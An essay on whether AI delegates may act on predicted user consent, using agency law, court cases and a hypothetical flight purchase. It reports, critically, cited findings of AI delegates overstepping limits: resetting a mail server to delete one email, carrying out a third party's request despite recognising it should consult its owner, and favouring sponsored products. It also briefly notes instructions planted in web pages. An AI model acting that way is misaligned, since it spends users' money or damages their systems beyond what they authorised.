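# AI delegates acting on predicted consent: what agency law allows and where it stops

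## What does it mean to act on predicted consent?

An AI delegate is software, built on an AI model, that acts for a person or an organisation. It may book a flight, order groceries, answer an email or delete files. Users rarely spell out every detail beforehand, so the delegate often settles a detail by estimating what the user would say if asked. Predicted consent is an estimate that the user would say yes, and the delegate acts on it when it proceeds without asking.

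People who act for others have faced the same problem for centuries, and the law of agency is the set of rules that developed to govern them. It covers estate agents, brokers, lawyers, shop managers and anyone else who deals with others on someone's behalf. The person who acts is the agent, the person they act for is the principal, and whoever the agent deals with is the third party. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, the rules come mostly from court decisions. Civil-law countries such as France have comparable rules in their codes, many of them under the contract of mandate, in which one person agrees to manage a matter for another.

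Software companies sell AI delegates as "AI agents", which can be confusing because "agent" has a different meaning in law. As Desai and Riedl point out in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), an agent in computer science is a tool that adds to what its user can do, whereas a legal agent extends the principal's legal personality. When a legal agent signs a contract within the limits of the job, the principal has to perform it.

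AI delegates already buy plane tickets. In Travel Weekly's *Agentic AI turns searches to sales*, a reporter had the assistant in the Comet browser book a flight with Southwest Airlines. It chose the fare class, filled in the passenger details and paid with the card stored in the reporter's airline account. It stopped once to ask for confirmation, because the reporter had told it to. Airlines disagree about whether to allow this. According to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*, United Airlines cited "unintended purchases" as one reason for its restriction, while Southwest has built a plugin for booking through ChatGPT.

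### A ticket to Lisbon

Suppose that Ana uses an AI delegate with access to her calendar and a stored payment card. It finds a flight to Lisbon for 340 euros, non-refundable, puts the chance that Ana would agree at 92%, and buys the ticket without asking her. What she had said beforehand comes in four versions:

- (a) "Find me a flight."
- (b) "Book a flight at a reasonable price."
- (c) "Book a flight under 300 euros."
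- (d) Nothing. The assistant saw a conference in Lisbon in her calendar.

The ticket, the price and the estimate are the same in every case. In practice, Ana's words would affect the estimate. A limit of 300 euros should lower it, though an assistant with a record of Ana overspending her own limits might still arrive at 92%. The cases differ in how much of the decision Ana made herself. With "Find me a flight", she asked for a search, and the assistant added the purchase. With "Book a flight at a reasonable price", she asked for a purchase but didn't say whether 340 euros was reasonable or whether she would accept a non-refundable ticket. With "under 300 euros", she set a price limit, and the assistant exceeded it by 40 euros. With only the calendar entry, the assistant had to assume even that she wanted to travel, when she may have meant to follow the conference online.

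Some companies want products that behave more like version (d). Fortune (2026) reports that Glenn Fogel, the head of Booking Holdings, which owns Booking.com, told a conference that travellers want an assistant that is "thinking ahead of you". In the article's scenario, the traveller still says "yes" once, and the software then rebooks the trip, gets a refund for the cancelled leg and orders a rental car. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which one high-level task sets off a chain of smaller actions across several services. Somebody likewise has to choose the airline, departure time, baggage allowance and cancellation terms for Ana's ticket, and even a user who said "book a flight" has probably said nothing about most of these.

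If the assistant's estimates are accurate, users would have agreed to 92 of every hundred purchases it makes with an estimate of 92%, and refused the other eight. At 340 euros each, the eight unwanted tickets would cost 2,720 euros. The assistant cannot tell from the estimate whether Ana would have refused hers.

### What makes someone an agent

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) is the standard summary of American common law on agency. It is not a statute, but courts often follow it. Its definition of agency has four parts: the principal shows the agent that she agrees to let the agent act for her, the agent agrees to do so, the agent acts on her behalf, and she has the right to control what the agent does. The relationship is also fiduciary, so the agent owes the principal loyalty.

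A principal and agent do not have to use the word "agency", and ordinarily they need no written document. The principal need not direct how the agent does the job but must at least have the right to control its goal, according to Kleinberger's textbook for law students, *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs* (2011). The version in which Ana said nothing may not meet this requirement, because the assistant picked the goal. One could reply that Ana switched the assistant on and gave it her calendar and her card. DeMott, who was the Restatement's Reporter (in effect its lead drafter), observes in *Ratification* that a principal's consent to representation can be very general and may extend to everything the agent does on the principal's behalf. How far Ana's consent went would then depend on what the assistant's set-up screens showed her and what she chose there. In narrow circumstances, the law also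 recognises an agency that does not depend on consent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives the example of agency of necessity, but a conference in a calendar is not the kind of emergency that would create one.

In agency law, a manifestation is anything a principal says or does that makes her wishes known. Silence may also count where a reasonable person would have objected, according to a Restatement comment that a Texas appeal court quoted in *Panamerican Operating, Inc. v. Maud Smith Estate*.

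An agent has actual authority to bind the principal by an act when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has made known, that she wants it done. Express authority covers what she directed, and implied authority covers the steps needed to do it. In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), an agent who has to drive a package across the country has implied authority to buy petrol on the principal's account.

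Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led the third party reasonably to believe. In an example from Kleinberger, an art collector writes to an auction house that a broker will bid for him, then privately tells the broker not to go above $25,000. The broker has often bid more than $50,000 for him. The broker has no right to exceed the new limit, but a higher bid can still bind the collector because the auction house was never told of it.

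Finally, ratification is the principal's later acceptance of an act done without authority. Under the American Law Institute's definition, the act then takes effect as if the agent had acted with actual authority.

Stern and Greenwood explain in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that software is not a legal entity and cannot make agreements in its own right. So for now, these terms fit Ana's assistant only by analogy.

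### Four things people call consent

If Ana takes the flight and enjoys Lisbon, a friend might say that she "was fine with it". The phrase covers four different situations.

Express consent is the simplest. Ana reads the offer and writes back, "Yes, buy the 340-euro one."

Consent can also follow from conduct. In another of Kleinberger's examples, two salespeople, Bernice and Joe, are in a hotel bar. Bernice tells Joe that it is Happy Hour and asks him to order another round and charge it to her room. Joe finds that Happy Hour has ended and the drinks are now full price. He tells Bernice, who waves him on. Her wave is a new manifestation of consent, so Joe may charge the drinks to her room. Before she waved, charging her the full price would have been unreasonable, given what she had said about Happy Hour. Repeated silence can have the same effect. If Ana's assistant had bought tickets to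 three earlier conferences, and she had seen each confirmation without objecting, she might well have consented by conduct to a fourth purchase of the same kind.

Joe would have been acting on predicted consent if he had never gone back to Bernice. He knows she is generous and is 92% sure she would not mind paying a few dollars more. He may well be right, but she has given no one any sign that she agrees.

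The last of the four is later approval, as when Ana finds the confirmation in her inbox and replies, "Great, thanks." If the assistant had no authority to buy the ticket, her reply could count as ratification of the purchase.

Of these, only predicted consent is a fact about the delegate's model. With a different model, the estimate may fall from 92% to 70%, even though Ana has said and done exactly the same things. Changing the model does not change her written yes, her silence over three earlier tickets or her thank-you note.

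The model based its estimate partly on Ana's own behaviour, and perhaps also on how other travellers behave. But her behaviour amounts to consent only if someone in the assistant's place could reasonably read it as agreement to this sort of purchase. If she once paid 400 euros for a flight she picked herself, that is good evidence of what she will spend, but nobody could reasonably read it as permission to buy flights for her.

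The difference matters because courts judge consent by outward signs. Kleinberger's textbook illustrates this with Henry II of England, who cried out in frustration for someone to rid him of Thomas Becket, the Archbishop of Canterbury. Four barons heard him and killed Becket. On Kleinberger's analysis, they acted as the king's agents even if he never wanted Becket dead, because his outburst, reasonably interpreted, showed consent. So legal consent can exist without the inner wish. Conversely, a prediction can be right about Ana's wishes and still not amount to legal consent if she has shown no sign of them.

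An engineer may find this emphasis on outward signs odd, because a good prediction narrows the gap between people's true preferences and the objective they specify for a machine. Desai and Riedl explain that computer science calls this gap the value alignment problem. For example, "under 300 euros" may be a poor statement of what Ana wants if the only flight under 300 euros lands at two in the morning. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) likens actual authority to a specification in computer science and notes that human agents, too, often have to act on an incomplete one. But when an agent fills in what is missing, the law ties the agent's belief to what the principal has made known.

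Even as a forecast, "she would agree if asked" is vague, because the answer depends on how someone asks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the AI company's programming assistant approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic suspects that many users click through the permission prompts by reflex, though part of the gap may arise because plans and single actions are different things to approve. A model trained on responses to the permission prompts would predict agreement almost every time. For Ana, 92% might describe how often she taps "OK" on her phone, or how often she would accept such a ticket after reading the fare conditions, which could be much lower.

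Later approval is also an unreliable guide, because to ratify an act, DeMott writes, the principal must know all the material facts and consent to that specific act. In Siener v. Zeff, a case she discusses, a lawyer settled his client's injury claim for $25,000 without authority and ran off with the money. The client recovered the same sum from a state bar fund for such victims. The other side's insurer argued that by taking it he had ratified the settlement, but the court would not find that he had without more facts. According to DeMott, silence alone does not show approval, but keeping the benefit of the act may, as may a history of dealings in which silence meant yes. Harris's *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court* examines fifteen Supreme Court cases behind the rule that later silence can bind a principal.

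Suppose Ana says nothing and boards the plane. Before the purchase, she would have asked herself whether the trip was worth 340 euros. Once the money is spent on a ticket she believes she cannot return, she only has to decide whether to use the seat. DeMott similarly notes that a principal may ratify merely to avoid a greater loss. An assistant that counted every flight taken as a correct prediction would overestimate its accuracy.

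### Two ways to be wrong

A prediction of consent can be wrong in two ways. The delegate may act when its user would have refused, leaving Ana with a ticket she does not want. Or it may hold back when she would have agreed, and the fare may rise before she looks. Anthropic has met both problems with the automated check that now replaces most permission prompts by default in Claude Code on several of its plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the check may let a risky action through when the user's intent is ambiguous, and it may occasionally block a harmless one.

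Asking avoids the first error but takes time. For AFAR's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*, a travel writer had Google's Gemini agent look for a nonstop flight from the Washington area to Cancún. The agent took 21 minutes to find a $767 fare and asked before paying. The writer found the process slower and harder than booking by hand. But the same article describes a hypothetical delegate that confuses two airport codes and buys a non-refundable ticket to Lansing, Michigan, for someone who wanted Los Angeles. In that case, pausing to ask would have been a minor inconvenience compared with being stuck with the wrong ticket.

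An AI delegate overreaches when it acts beyond what the principal authorised, even if it correctly predicts what the principal would accept. If Ana set a limit of 300 euros but would gladly have paid 340, an assistant that books a 340-euro fare has predicted correctly but exceeded her limit. An assistant can also predict wrongly without overreaching. If Ana asked for "a reasonable price" while privately hoping to pay 200 euros, and 340 is an ordinary fare on that route, an assistant that books at 340 may have predicted her answer wrongly but stayed within her instructions.

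A programmer can compare the two errors by their expected losses. Let *p* be the chance that Ana would agree, *c* the loss if the assistant buys a ticket she would have refused, and *b* the loss if it fails to buy one she wanted. If the only choice is between buying and doing nothing, buying has the lower expected loss when (1 − *p*)*c* < *pb*, which means *p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*). With *p* at 0.92 and *c* at 340 euros, the assistant should buy if missing the ticket would cost Ana more than about 30 euros, which could happen with a modest rise in the fare. This calculation gives equal weight to a euro lost by acting and a euro lost by waiting, but agency law treats the two errors differently.

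## Can agency law apply to software at all?

Under American common law, Ana's assistant cannot be her agent, since software cannot agree to act for her. An agent also owes duties to the principal and must compensate her if it breaks them, but a program has no money and nobody can sue it. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous paper submitted to the AI conference ICLR 2026, adds that a developer can program software to act dutifully without placing it under a legal duty.

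According to a comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement, quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". The comment adds, "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." An instrumentality is a means by which someone acts.

Kolt describes this as the apparent consensus but notes that the Restatement's words "at present" leave room for a different rule later. The Restatement also cites only one article in support and none of the earlier scholarship that disagreed. Fischer, for instance, argued in 1997 that the law should treat a computer like a human agent when a principal uses it as one. The same section of the Restatement lets any entity serve as an agent if it has the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. A legislature could therefore remove part of the obstacle by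 giving software that capacity.

### Tool, agent or the provider's means

Until that happens, there are three main ways to fit Ana's assistant into the law, and they give its 92% estimate very different weight.

One approach is to follow the Restatement and treat the assistant as a tool. DeMott once compared such software to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If Ana typed the wrong date into a booking form, the booking would ordinarily still be hers. By the same reasoning, she bought the Lisbon ticket herself, subject to any statutes on automated contracts. The assistant's estimate of whether she would consent has no legal effect because it is part of how the tool works, and the result would be the same if the estimate were 12%. Her 300-euro limit is treated as a setting that failed, which may give her a complaint against the provider.

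The comparison with a typewriter is weaker than it used to be. In 2000 Radin wrote that computers do not know "when you meant 100 even though you typed 1000". Kolt doubts that this still holds for powerful language models. But software that reads 1000 as 100 is acting on a guess about what the user wanted, and a wrong guess is not her typing error. The tool model treats both mistakes as her own acts, because it has no category for an unauthorised act. In the version where Ana said nothing, it still makes her the buyer of the ticket.

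Courts could instead treat the assistant as if it were an agent. It would still have no rights or duties of its own, but the limits on an agent's authority would apply to its actions. The estimate would then matter only to the extent that it was based on something Ana had said or done. However high the score, the assistant would have no authority to spend 340 euros when the limit was 300.

One difficulty for this model is that an agent's authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and Kolt notes that it is controversial whether software believes anything. Law professors Ayres and Balkin, whom Kolt cites, suggest applying objective standards to programs that lack intentions. For Ana, that could mean asking what a reasonable human assistant would have concluded from her words.

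Scholars disagree about whether agency law suits software better or worse as the software becomes more independent. Chopra and White see agency as a continuum and think the case for applying its rules gets stronger as software becomes more autonomous. Scherer similarly observes that agency law already accounts for agents who use discretion and sometimes go against their instructions. Chesterman thinks agency law stops being useful once software acts that independently. A principal is not liable for acts outside the agent's actual or apparent authority, and this rule presumes that the agent can be held responsible for them, which software can't be.

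If Ana is not bound by the purchase, the airline cannot recover anything from her assistant. The two sides are partly answering different questions, because rules on authority can be used to show that an assistant overreached even if someone else has to pay.

The remaining possibility is that the provider is the agent and the software is its means of doing the job. A company can agree to act, owe duties, own assets and be sued. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives the example of LitAI, a fictitious literary agency that uses AI delegates to pitch new authors' work to hundreds of publishers. LitAI is the author's agent. The paper rejects the idea that the software is a subagent, meaning someone the agent appoints to do part of the work. A subagent must be personally liable to the author and put her interests ahead of LitAI's, and the software can do neither reliably. That leaves the provider as the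 only plausible agent, with full responsibility for what its software does.

On this view the 92% is the provider's judgement, because the provider designed the estimate and chose the score at which the assistant buys without asking. If a travel agency told its clerks to buy whenever they felt 92% sure, a client could fairly hold the agency responsible for that policy. Ana's provider would likewise have a duty to produce the estimate with reasonable care, obey her price limit, and tell her facts she would want to know, such as that the ticket was non-refundable. Its duty of loyalty would also forbid it to tilt the estimate towards "yes" to earn undisclosed commissions.

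The provider could answer that it sold Ana a program and never undertook to act for her. *Agents Aren't Agents* also warns that the parties can modify an agent's duties by contract, and that providers often use their terms of service to cap liability or rule out class actions. So even if the provider was Ana's agent, it may have promised her very little.

It also matters whose assistant Ana uses. In another of the paper's examples, a customer asks Alaska Airlines' AI delegate to book a flight from San Francisco to Seattle for under $300. The customer is at best a third party, even though the software is serving her interests. If Ana had booked through the airline's assistant, it would have been acting for the seller, even if it had estimated her wishes just as carefully.

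### What the law of human agents can contribute

Kolt uses agency law, together with the economics of delegation, to identify what tends to go wrong when one person hands a task to another. He does not argue that courts should apply agency law directly to software. In his main example, a user tells an AI delegate to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user does not say which platform to use, what to sell or how to market it, so the delegate needs discretion. Ana's assistant also needs discretion when she asks for "a reasonable price".

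Kolt also identifies an information problem. Before Ana relies on the assistant, she has little way of knowing how good it is at this sort of task. Afterwards, she may struggle to tell whether it did the job well, for example because she never sees the fares it passed over. Loyalty is also a problem, even if the software has no interests of its own, because the company behind it has commercial interests. The delegate might use Ana's confidential information to create marketing or train new models.

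Kolt is less hopeful about the usual remedies. A principal can offer a human agent a share of the profits, but robots, as Lemley and Casey put it, "don't necessarily care about money". Programming them to care could make things worse because, as Oliver points out, a program with its own resources to protect would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. A bonus also doesn't help when software fails because it cannot do the task, which happens often.

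Monitoring is difficult when a delegate acts fast and at large scale, and a user who checks every step gains little by delegating. A second AI system could check instead, but it may have the same weaknesses as the first. Fines, prison and disgrace do not deter a program.

Desai and Riedl reply that Kolt is judging software by legal tools made for people. They also reject applying agency law directly to software, but they use it to specify the harms that engineers should prevent. They rely largely on APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests data or actions from another. A program can get only what the interface allows. For example, a payment service that declined charges above 300 euros would have stopped the purchase that broke Ana's limit, whatever the assistant had estimated.

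They also think software may be easier to monitor than people. Kolt partly agrees, since developers can have a delegate log its actions automatically and can run experiments on it that they could not run on an employee. But he cautions that the reasoning a model writes out may not reflect how it reached a decision.

A payment limit works when Ana has named a figure, but it cannot establish whether 340 euros is reasonable or whether she wants to go to Lisbon. The assistant relies most on prediction in those cases, and there the proposal depends on training. Desai and Riedl find that computer science's theory of agents has no equivalent of the duty of loyalty or the rules on conflicts of interest, and they want developers to build both into value alignment. That might discourage an assistant from favouring its provider's partners, but even a perfectly loyal assistant could misjudge what Ana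 wants.

Their other criticism is that Kolt focuses on harm to principals and neglects the third party's need to trust the deal. Kolt does discuss harm to outsiders, such as customers who suffer unfair price discrimination, but the point about trust is a good one. The airline that sells a seat to Ana's assistant does not see the 92% estimate or her instructions. If the sale were valid only when the estimate turned out to be right, the airline could not tell whether it had sold the seat.

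Desai and Riedl refuse to call software an agent in the legal sense partly because they fear that doing so could lead to legal personhood for software, which companies could then use to shield themselves from liability.

### Objections to the analogy

*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, an undated preprint by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, argues that the comparison between AI and human agents fails at several points. It shares figures and whole passages with *Agents Aren't Agents*, which is posted on Cheong's website. The two are probably versions of the same paper, so they should not count as independent support for each other.

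Their argument starts with who controls the assistant. One company may train the model, another host it and a third build the assistant around it, and each affects what the assistant does. Ana cannot inspect or change most of this system, and she has no contract with most of the companies. Outsiders can also interfere by planting instructions in a document or web page that the assistant reads. This makes it hard to say who the agent is, or whether Ana has the control that agency requires.

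But human agents also work through organisations and intermediaries, as Cheong and colleagues acknowledge. They note that the law treats each link in such a chain as a separate pair of principal and agent. A travel agency can act for its client even though another company wrote its booking system. Ana's agency relationship would be with the company that offered her the assistant, and that company would have to deal with its own suppliers. This answer is less convincing if she assembled the assistant herself from freely available parts, because then no company is providing it to her.

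The next objection is that software cannot perform an agent's duties. Cheong and colleagues collect a good deal of evidence for this:

- Wu and colleagues tested 23 language models on product recommendations. Most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.
- Shapira and colleagues recorded an AI delegate that reset an entire mail server to delete one email. Another recognised that it should consult its owner before carrying out someone else's request, then carried it out anyway.
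- Rabanser and colleagues evaluated 14 leading AI delegates and found that 18 months of gains in accuracy had not produced similar gains in reliability.

They also cite research showing that models tend to be overconfident when they state how confident they are. If Ana's assistant produced its 92% that way, the true rate of agreement could be much lower.

These are serious failures, though some of the research the paper cites dates from 2022 to 2024 and describes older models. They show that software may perform the duties badly, but this doesn't mean that nobody can owe them. A careless broker is still an agent and is liable for his carelessness. If the provider is the agent, the duties fall on a company that can test its product and withdraw it. The evidence is a stronger objection to treating the software itself as an agent, because that approach compares the software's conduct with what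 a reasonable person would have done, and the software may depart from that standard unpredictably.

Cheong and colleagues add that no professional standard exists for judging whether an AI delegate took enough care. Courts can judge a broker or a surgeon against licensing rules and past cases, whereas AI benchmarks mainly rank models against each other. Ayres and Balkin propose a minimum standard, that people should not be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with software.

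The last objection is that software can't be held accountable as people can. The law deters misconduct by human agents partly by threatening their income, reputation and freedom, and software has none of these to lose. But a corporation can't go to prison either, and Solum noted decades ago that corporations raise a similar difficulty. The threat can still deter the people who run the company. Jacob and Shapira argue that the producers of AI systems may be highly sensitive to damage to their reputations.

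Holding companies responsible also has problems. Cheong and colleagues point out that, without internal records, an outsider often cannot tell whether a harmful act came from poor testing or a deliberate trade-off, or which company was at fault. They also doubt that courts can use respondeat superior, the rule that makes employers answer for wrongs their employees commit at work. Courts decide what counts as "at work" using factors such as whether the employee had personal motives, which software lacks.

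That rule covers civil wrongs such as negligence, so its poor fit matters little to whether Ana is bound by a ticket purchase. The difficulty of proof matters more. To address it, the paper proposes better records of what AI delegates do and legal presumptions against the party that controls the evidence. Both proposals are compatible with treating the provider as the agent.

### What tribunals have decided

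In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, and the airline refused to honour it. He took the dispute to a civil tribunal in British Columbia. According to Desai and Riedl, Air Canada argued in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument.

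The result fits more than one of the models. A company is responsible for what it tells customers through a tool, and it can also be responsible for what its representatives tell them. The tribunal refused to let the business use its software to avoid responsibility, but the business was in the principal's position, and the person who complained was the third party.

*Mobley v. Workday* comes closer to treating a provider as an agent. Workday supplies AI software for screening job applicants. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that on 12 July 2024, a federal court in California let a claim proceed that the company had acted as an employer's agent. The alleged agent was the company, not its program, and the ruling did not establish that Workday was an agent.

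Neither case involved an AI delegate predicting what its user would agree to. Air Canada did not argue that its chatbot offered the discount because it predicted the airline would approve, and the claim against Workday was about screening applicants, not a purchase an employer had never authorised.

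## When does a belief about the principal's wishes amount to authority?

For human agents, section 2.01 of the Restatement sets out which beliefs about a principal's wishes confer authority. As the American Law Institute words it, an agent has actual authority for an act if:

- the agent believes that the principal wishes the agent to do it
- the belief is reasonable
- the belief accords with the principal's manifestations to the agent
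- the agent holds the belief at the time of acting.

This test requires the assistant to believe that Ana wishes it to buy the ticket, which isn't quite the same as estimating that she would agree if asked. Someone may accept nearly every fare her assistant proposes and still want to see each one before paying. If Ana is like that, the assistant could be right to estimate a 92% chance that she would say yes to the 340-euro ticket, even though there is only a small chance that she wants the assistant to buy it without asking.

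The agent must also hold the belief. Suppose Ana tells a human assistant, "Book the Central again, I loved the roof terrace." The Central has no terrace, and the assistant realises she means the hotel across the road. Although Ana named the Central, the assistant doesn't believe she wants to stay there, and so has no actual authority to book it.

The agent must hold the belief when it acts. Ana's delight a week later doesn't show that the assistant had authority, though it may lead to ratification. Under section 3.09, authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If Ana asks for a flight to the Lisbon conference and the organisers then cancel the conference, the assistant should not book the flight, even though she hasn't withdrawn her request.

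A prediction can therefore take authority away even if Ana says nothing, but it can't create authority that way, because section 3.01 requires a manifestation that expresses her assent. This difference makes practical sense because an assistant that stops by mistake can usually ask her and carry on, while one that buys by mistake has already spent her money.

### How to read the principal's words

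Under section 2.02, which Open Casebook reproduces, a principal's words have the meaning the agent knows she intends. If the agent doesn't know her meaning, they have the meaning a reasonable person in the agent's position would give them, considering the context, the circumstances the agent has notice of, and the agent's fiduciary duty to her.

Suppose Ana has worked with the same human assistant for years and always writes "find me a flight" when she wants one booked. The assistant knows this, so the message authorises a purchase, even though a stranger would read it as a request for a search. A private meaning can also narrow authority. If the assistant knows that by "a reasonable price" Ana means no more than 200 euros, the instruction doesn't authorise a 340-euro ticket, even if that fare is normal for the route.

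The reference to fiduciary duty prevents an agent from choosing whichever reading suits the agent best. If "a reasonable price" could mean 250 or 350 euros, an assistant whose provider earns a commission can't settle on 350 for that reason.

Under section 33 of the older Restatement (Second), from 1958, an agent could do what it reasonably inferred the principal wanted, based on her manifestations and the facts it knew or should have known. Authority still began with the principal's words or conduct, and section 33 was a rule for interpreting authority she had already given. The newer text makes this clearer because it refers to the surrounding circumstances as context for reading her manifestations. Someone defending Ana's assistant might prefer the older wording because her calendar and spending history are facts, but under section 33 those facts could only help interpret authority she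 had already given.

### A prediction without a manifestation

In two California cases, someone acted for another person who had given no sign of agreeing to it. Both concern arbitration, a private procedure that replaces a court case. In one, a nursing home patient named Kinder claimed compensation for an injury. According to the law firm Severson & Werson, her adult child had signed the home's arbitration agreement for her. The trial court refused to send her claim to arbitration. As the California Court of Appeal recounts, the trial judge found no evidence that Kinder had done anything to indicate that someone else could sign for her. The home relied on the signers' own claims of authority. The appeal court upheld the decision.

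Another law firm, Horvitz & Levy, describes Rogers v. Roseville, in which a man named Richard signed a similar agreement for a resident who had not told him to sign anything. The appeal court held that Richard's conduct could not make him the resident's agent, and that the resident's failure to object when Richard signed admissions documents was not enough either.

The people who signed may well have been right about what the residents would have accepted, but this made no difference to either result because the residents had given no sign of authorising them.

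Under section 2.02, an agent's authority extends to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". If Ana's objective is to attend the conference, those acts could include arranging her travel. But the assistant's understanding of her objectives must accord with her manifestations and with what a reasonable person would infer from the circumstances in which she made it her agent, so it can't derive authority from an objective it has only guessed.

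### "Find me a flight" and the calendar entry

In version (a), Ana said, "Find me a flight." This is a manifestation, so the question is whether it covers a purchase. In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency*, Paul asks Adam to auction his hand-painted figurines but doesn't mention accepting bids. Adam may accept them anyway, because he can't sell anything at an auction otherwise. A search for a flight, however, can succeed without a purchase.

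Ana's choice of verb also counts against the assistant. The Kentucky Court of Appeals (2014) quotes a rule from the older Restatement that authorising a particular act tends to show that the principal did not intend to give wider authority. Desai and Riedl imagine a user who tells an AI delegate to "plan and book" a two-week trip to Bora Bora, with some beach time and "some cool experiences". Unlike Ana, that user has clearly asked for a purchase, while leaving almost everything else open.

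So in version (a), the assistant probably had no authority to buy the ticket. It might have had authority if it knew that Ana says "find" when she means "book", or if she had added, "My card is on file and I must be there by Thursday." Without such evidence, a reasonable assistant would have shown her the fare and waited for her approval.

Version (d), in which Ana's calendar shows only the conference, is easier. She may have made the entry to remind herself of the date, or the organisers' software may have added it. Either way, the entry doesn't express a wish for anyone to buy her a ticket.

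The same entry could matter a great deal if Ana had told the assistant to book flights for the conferences in her calendar, because it would then identify the conference, city and dates. In version (d) the assistant has the same information, and its estimate might be equally high, but it has no instruction to apply the information to. Ana's set-up choices might supply an instruction. If she had switched on a feature labelled "book travel for my events", the assistant would have a case for authority, but a feature labelled "suggest travel" would not give it one.

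### Acts with unexpected consequences

A broad instruction doesn't authorise every act that would help carry it out. Under a comment to section 2.02, the consequences of an act may give a reasonable agent cause to doubt that the principal authorised it. The comment covers crimes and torts (civil wrongs such as negligence), acts with no prospect of benefit to the principal, such as giving away her property, and acts with significant legal consequences that are separate from the transaction she asked for.

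Open Casebook illustrates the last point with an example in which Paul hires Adam to buy first-edition gaming books. Adam may sign an agreement to purchase them. But suppose the seller is Paul's enemy from school and adds a clause requiring Paul to arbitrate his claims over being bullied there. Adam has no authority to sign that agreement, because a reasonable person wouldn't understand a request to buy books as permission to give up a trial over something unrelated.

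The result is the same if Adam is Paul's tax and estate lawyer. The textbook takes this variation from *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina, Inc.* (2018), in which such a lawyer signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form. The court held that the lawyer lacked authority. A client may trust a lawyer with tax and estate planning but not with deciding whether a dispute with a hospital goes to court. A prediction that the client would have signed the form, as many patients do, would not have given the lawyer authority to sign it.

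Even a general power of attorney, which authorizes one person to act for another, may not cover a particular decision. In the Kentucky Supreme Court case *Ping v. Beverly Enterprises, Inc.* (2012), a daughter who had held her mother's general power of attorney sued the owners of her mother's nursing home. The home's admissions papers had included an optional arbitration agreement. According to the National Law Review's *Does Ping Still Pack a Punch?* (2013), the court ruled that a power covering property, financial affairs and health care did not extend to that agreement. The article also reports a later Kentucky case in which a broader power did.

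As the Kentucky Supreme Court (2018) recounts, the Kentucky court later went further and required a power of attorney to state clearly that the agent could agree to arbitration before a dispute arose. In 2017 the US Supreme Court rejected this rule because it singled out arbitration agreements, contrary to federal law. Courts may still use ordinary principles to decide what a grant of authority covers.

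California's Supreme Court reached a result similar to *Ping* in *Harrod v. Country Oaks Partners, LLC* (2024). According to Horvitz & Levy, it held that an agent appointed for health-care decisions could choose care providers and treatment but could not enter into a separate, optional arbitration agreement. In *Blanton v. Womancare* (1985), excerpted by the legal research company Alexi, the same court had said that a client who hires a lawyer to take a dispute to court has a right to be consulted before the lawyer moves it to arbitration. That case concerned apparent authority, and the lawyer's position alone did not entitle the other side to assume that the client had agreed.

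Nearly all these cases are about arbitration, so they don't show that every unusual term lies outside an agent's authority. An agent authorized to buy a plane ticket can ordinarily accept the airline's standard conditions, since nobody can buy a ticket without them. The non-refundable fare is also a normal part of buying a flight, although it affects whether 340 euros was a reasonable price.

Suppose Ana asks her AI assistant for a flight under 300 euros, and it finds that the fare drops from 340 to 290 if she takes out the airline's credit card. The assistant may predict with great confidence that she would like to save the money, but her request doesn't authorise it to open a credit account, which is a separate legal commitment.

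### When the agent is software

If software has no beliefs, a court could look instead at the beliefs of the provider's staff, but they don't know about Ana's ticket. They may believe that the model's estimates are usually accurate, but that is a belief about users in general.

The objective standard that Ayres and Balkin suggest avoids this problem. It would change little, because section 2.01 already requires a reasonable belief. A principal would mainly lose the protection she has when her agent doesn't in fact believe that she wants the act.

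The estimate could restore some of that protection. Suppose Ana's words, taken at face value, allowed the purchase, but the model estimated a 12% chance that she would agree. A court could treat the low estimate much as it would a human agent's disbelief and find that the assistant lacked authority, though a high estimate can't create authority. But providers might respond to such rulings by not recording the estimates.

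#### Profiles

An assistant may base its estimate on a profile of Ana that combines the fares she has paid, the trips she has taken and the choices of similar travellers. Other travellers' choices can't be her manifestations, because she had no part in them. Her own bookings are her conduct, but section 2.01 concerns manifestations to the agent. Likewise, if Ana writes to a friend in a private message, "I wish someone would just book Lisbon for me," she is talking to the friend, and may have forgotten that the assistant can read it.

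If Ana ticks a box on a settings page to accept non-refundable fares up to 350 euros, she has made her wishes known to the assistant, which may rely on them once she asks it to book. But the assistant may also write entries itself, and "Accepts non-refundable fares" looks the same in a database whether Ana ticked the box or the model inferred it from her bookings. An inferred entry is only the assistant's claim about her, and the nursing home in Kinder lost because it had only the claims of the people who signed. A provider that wants to rely on such entries should at least mark which ones came from the user.

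#### Past approvals

Past approvals are usually better evidence, because Ana gave them to the assistant, but what they authorise depends on how they came about. Suppose the assistant asked before buying each of three conference flights, and she said yes each time. This shows that she likes such flights, but also that she is used to being asked. Now suppose it bought all three without asking and told her promptly, and she used the tickets without complaint. A reasonable assistant could conclude that she is content for it to keep buying such flights without asking.

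Only the tickets bought without asking Ana suggest that she is happy not to be asked, though a statistical model might treat these histories alike or even give more weight to the explicit approvals. For the same reason, Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users approve the great majority of permission prompts doesn't show that they would be happy without the prompts.

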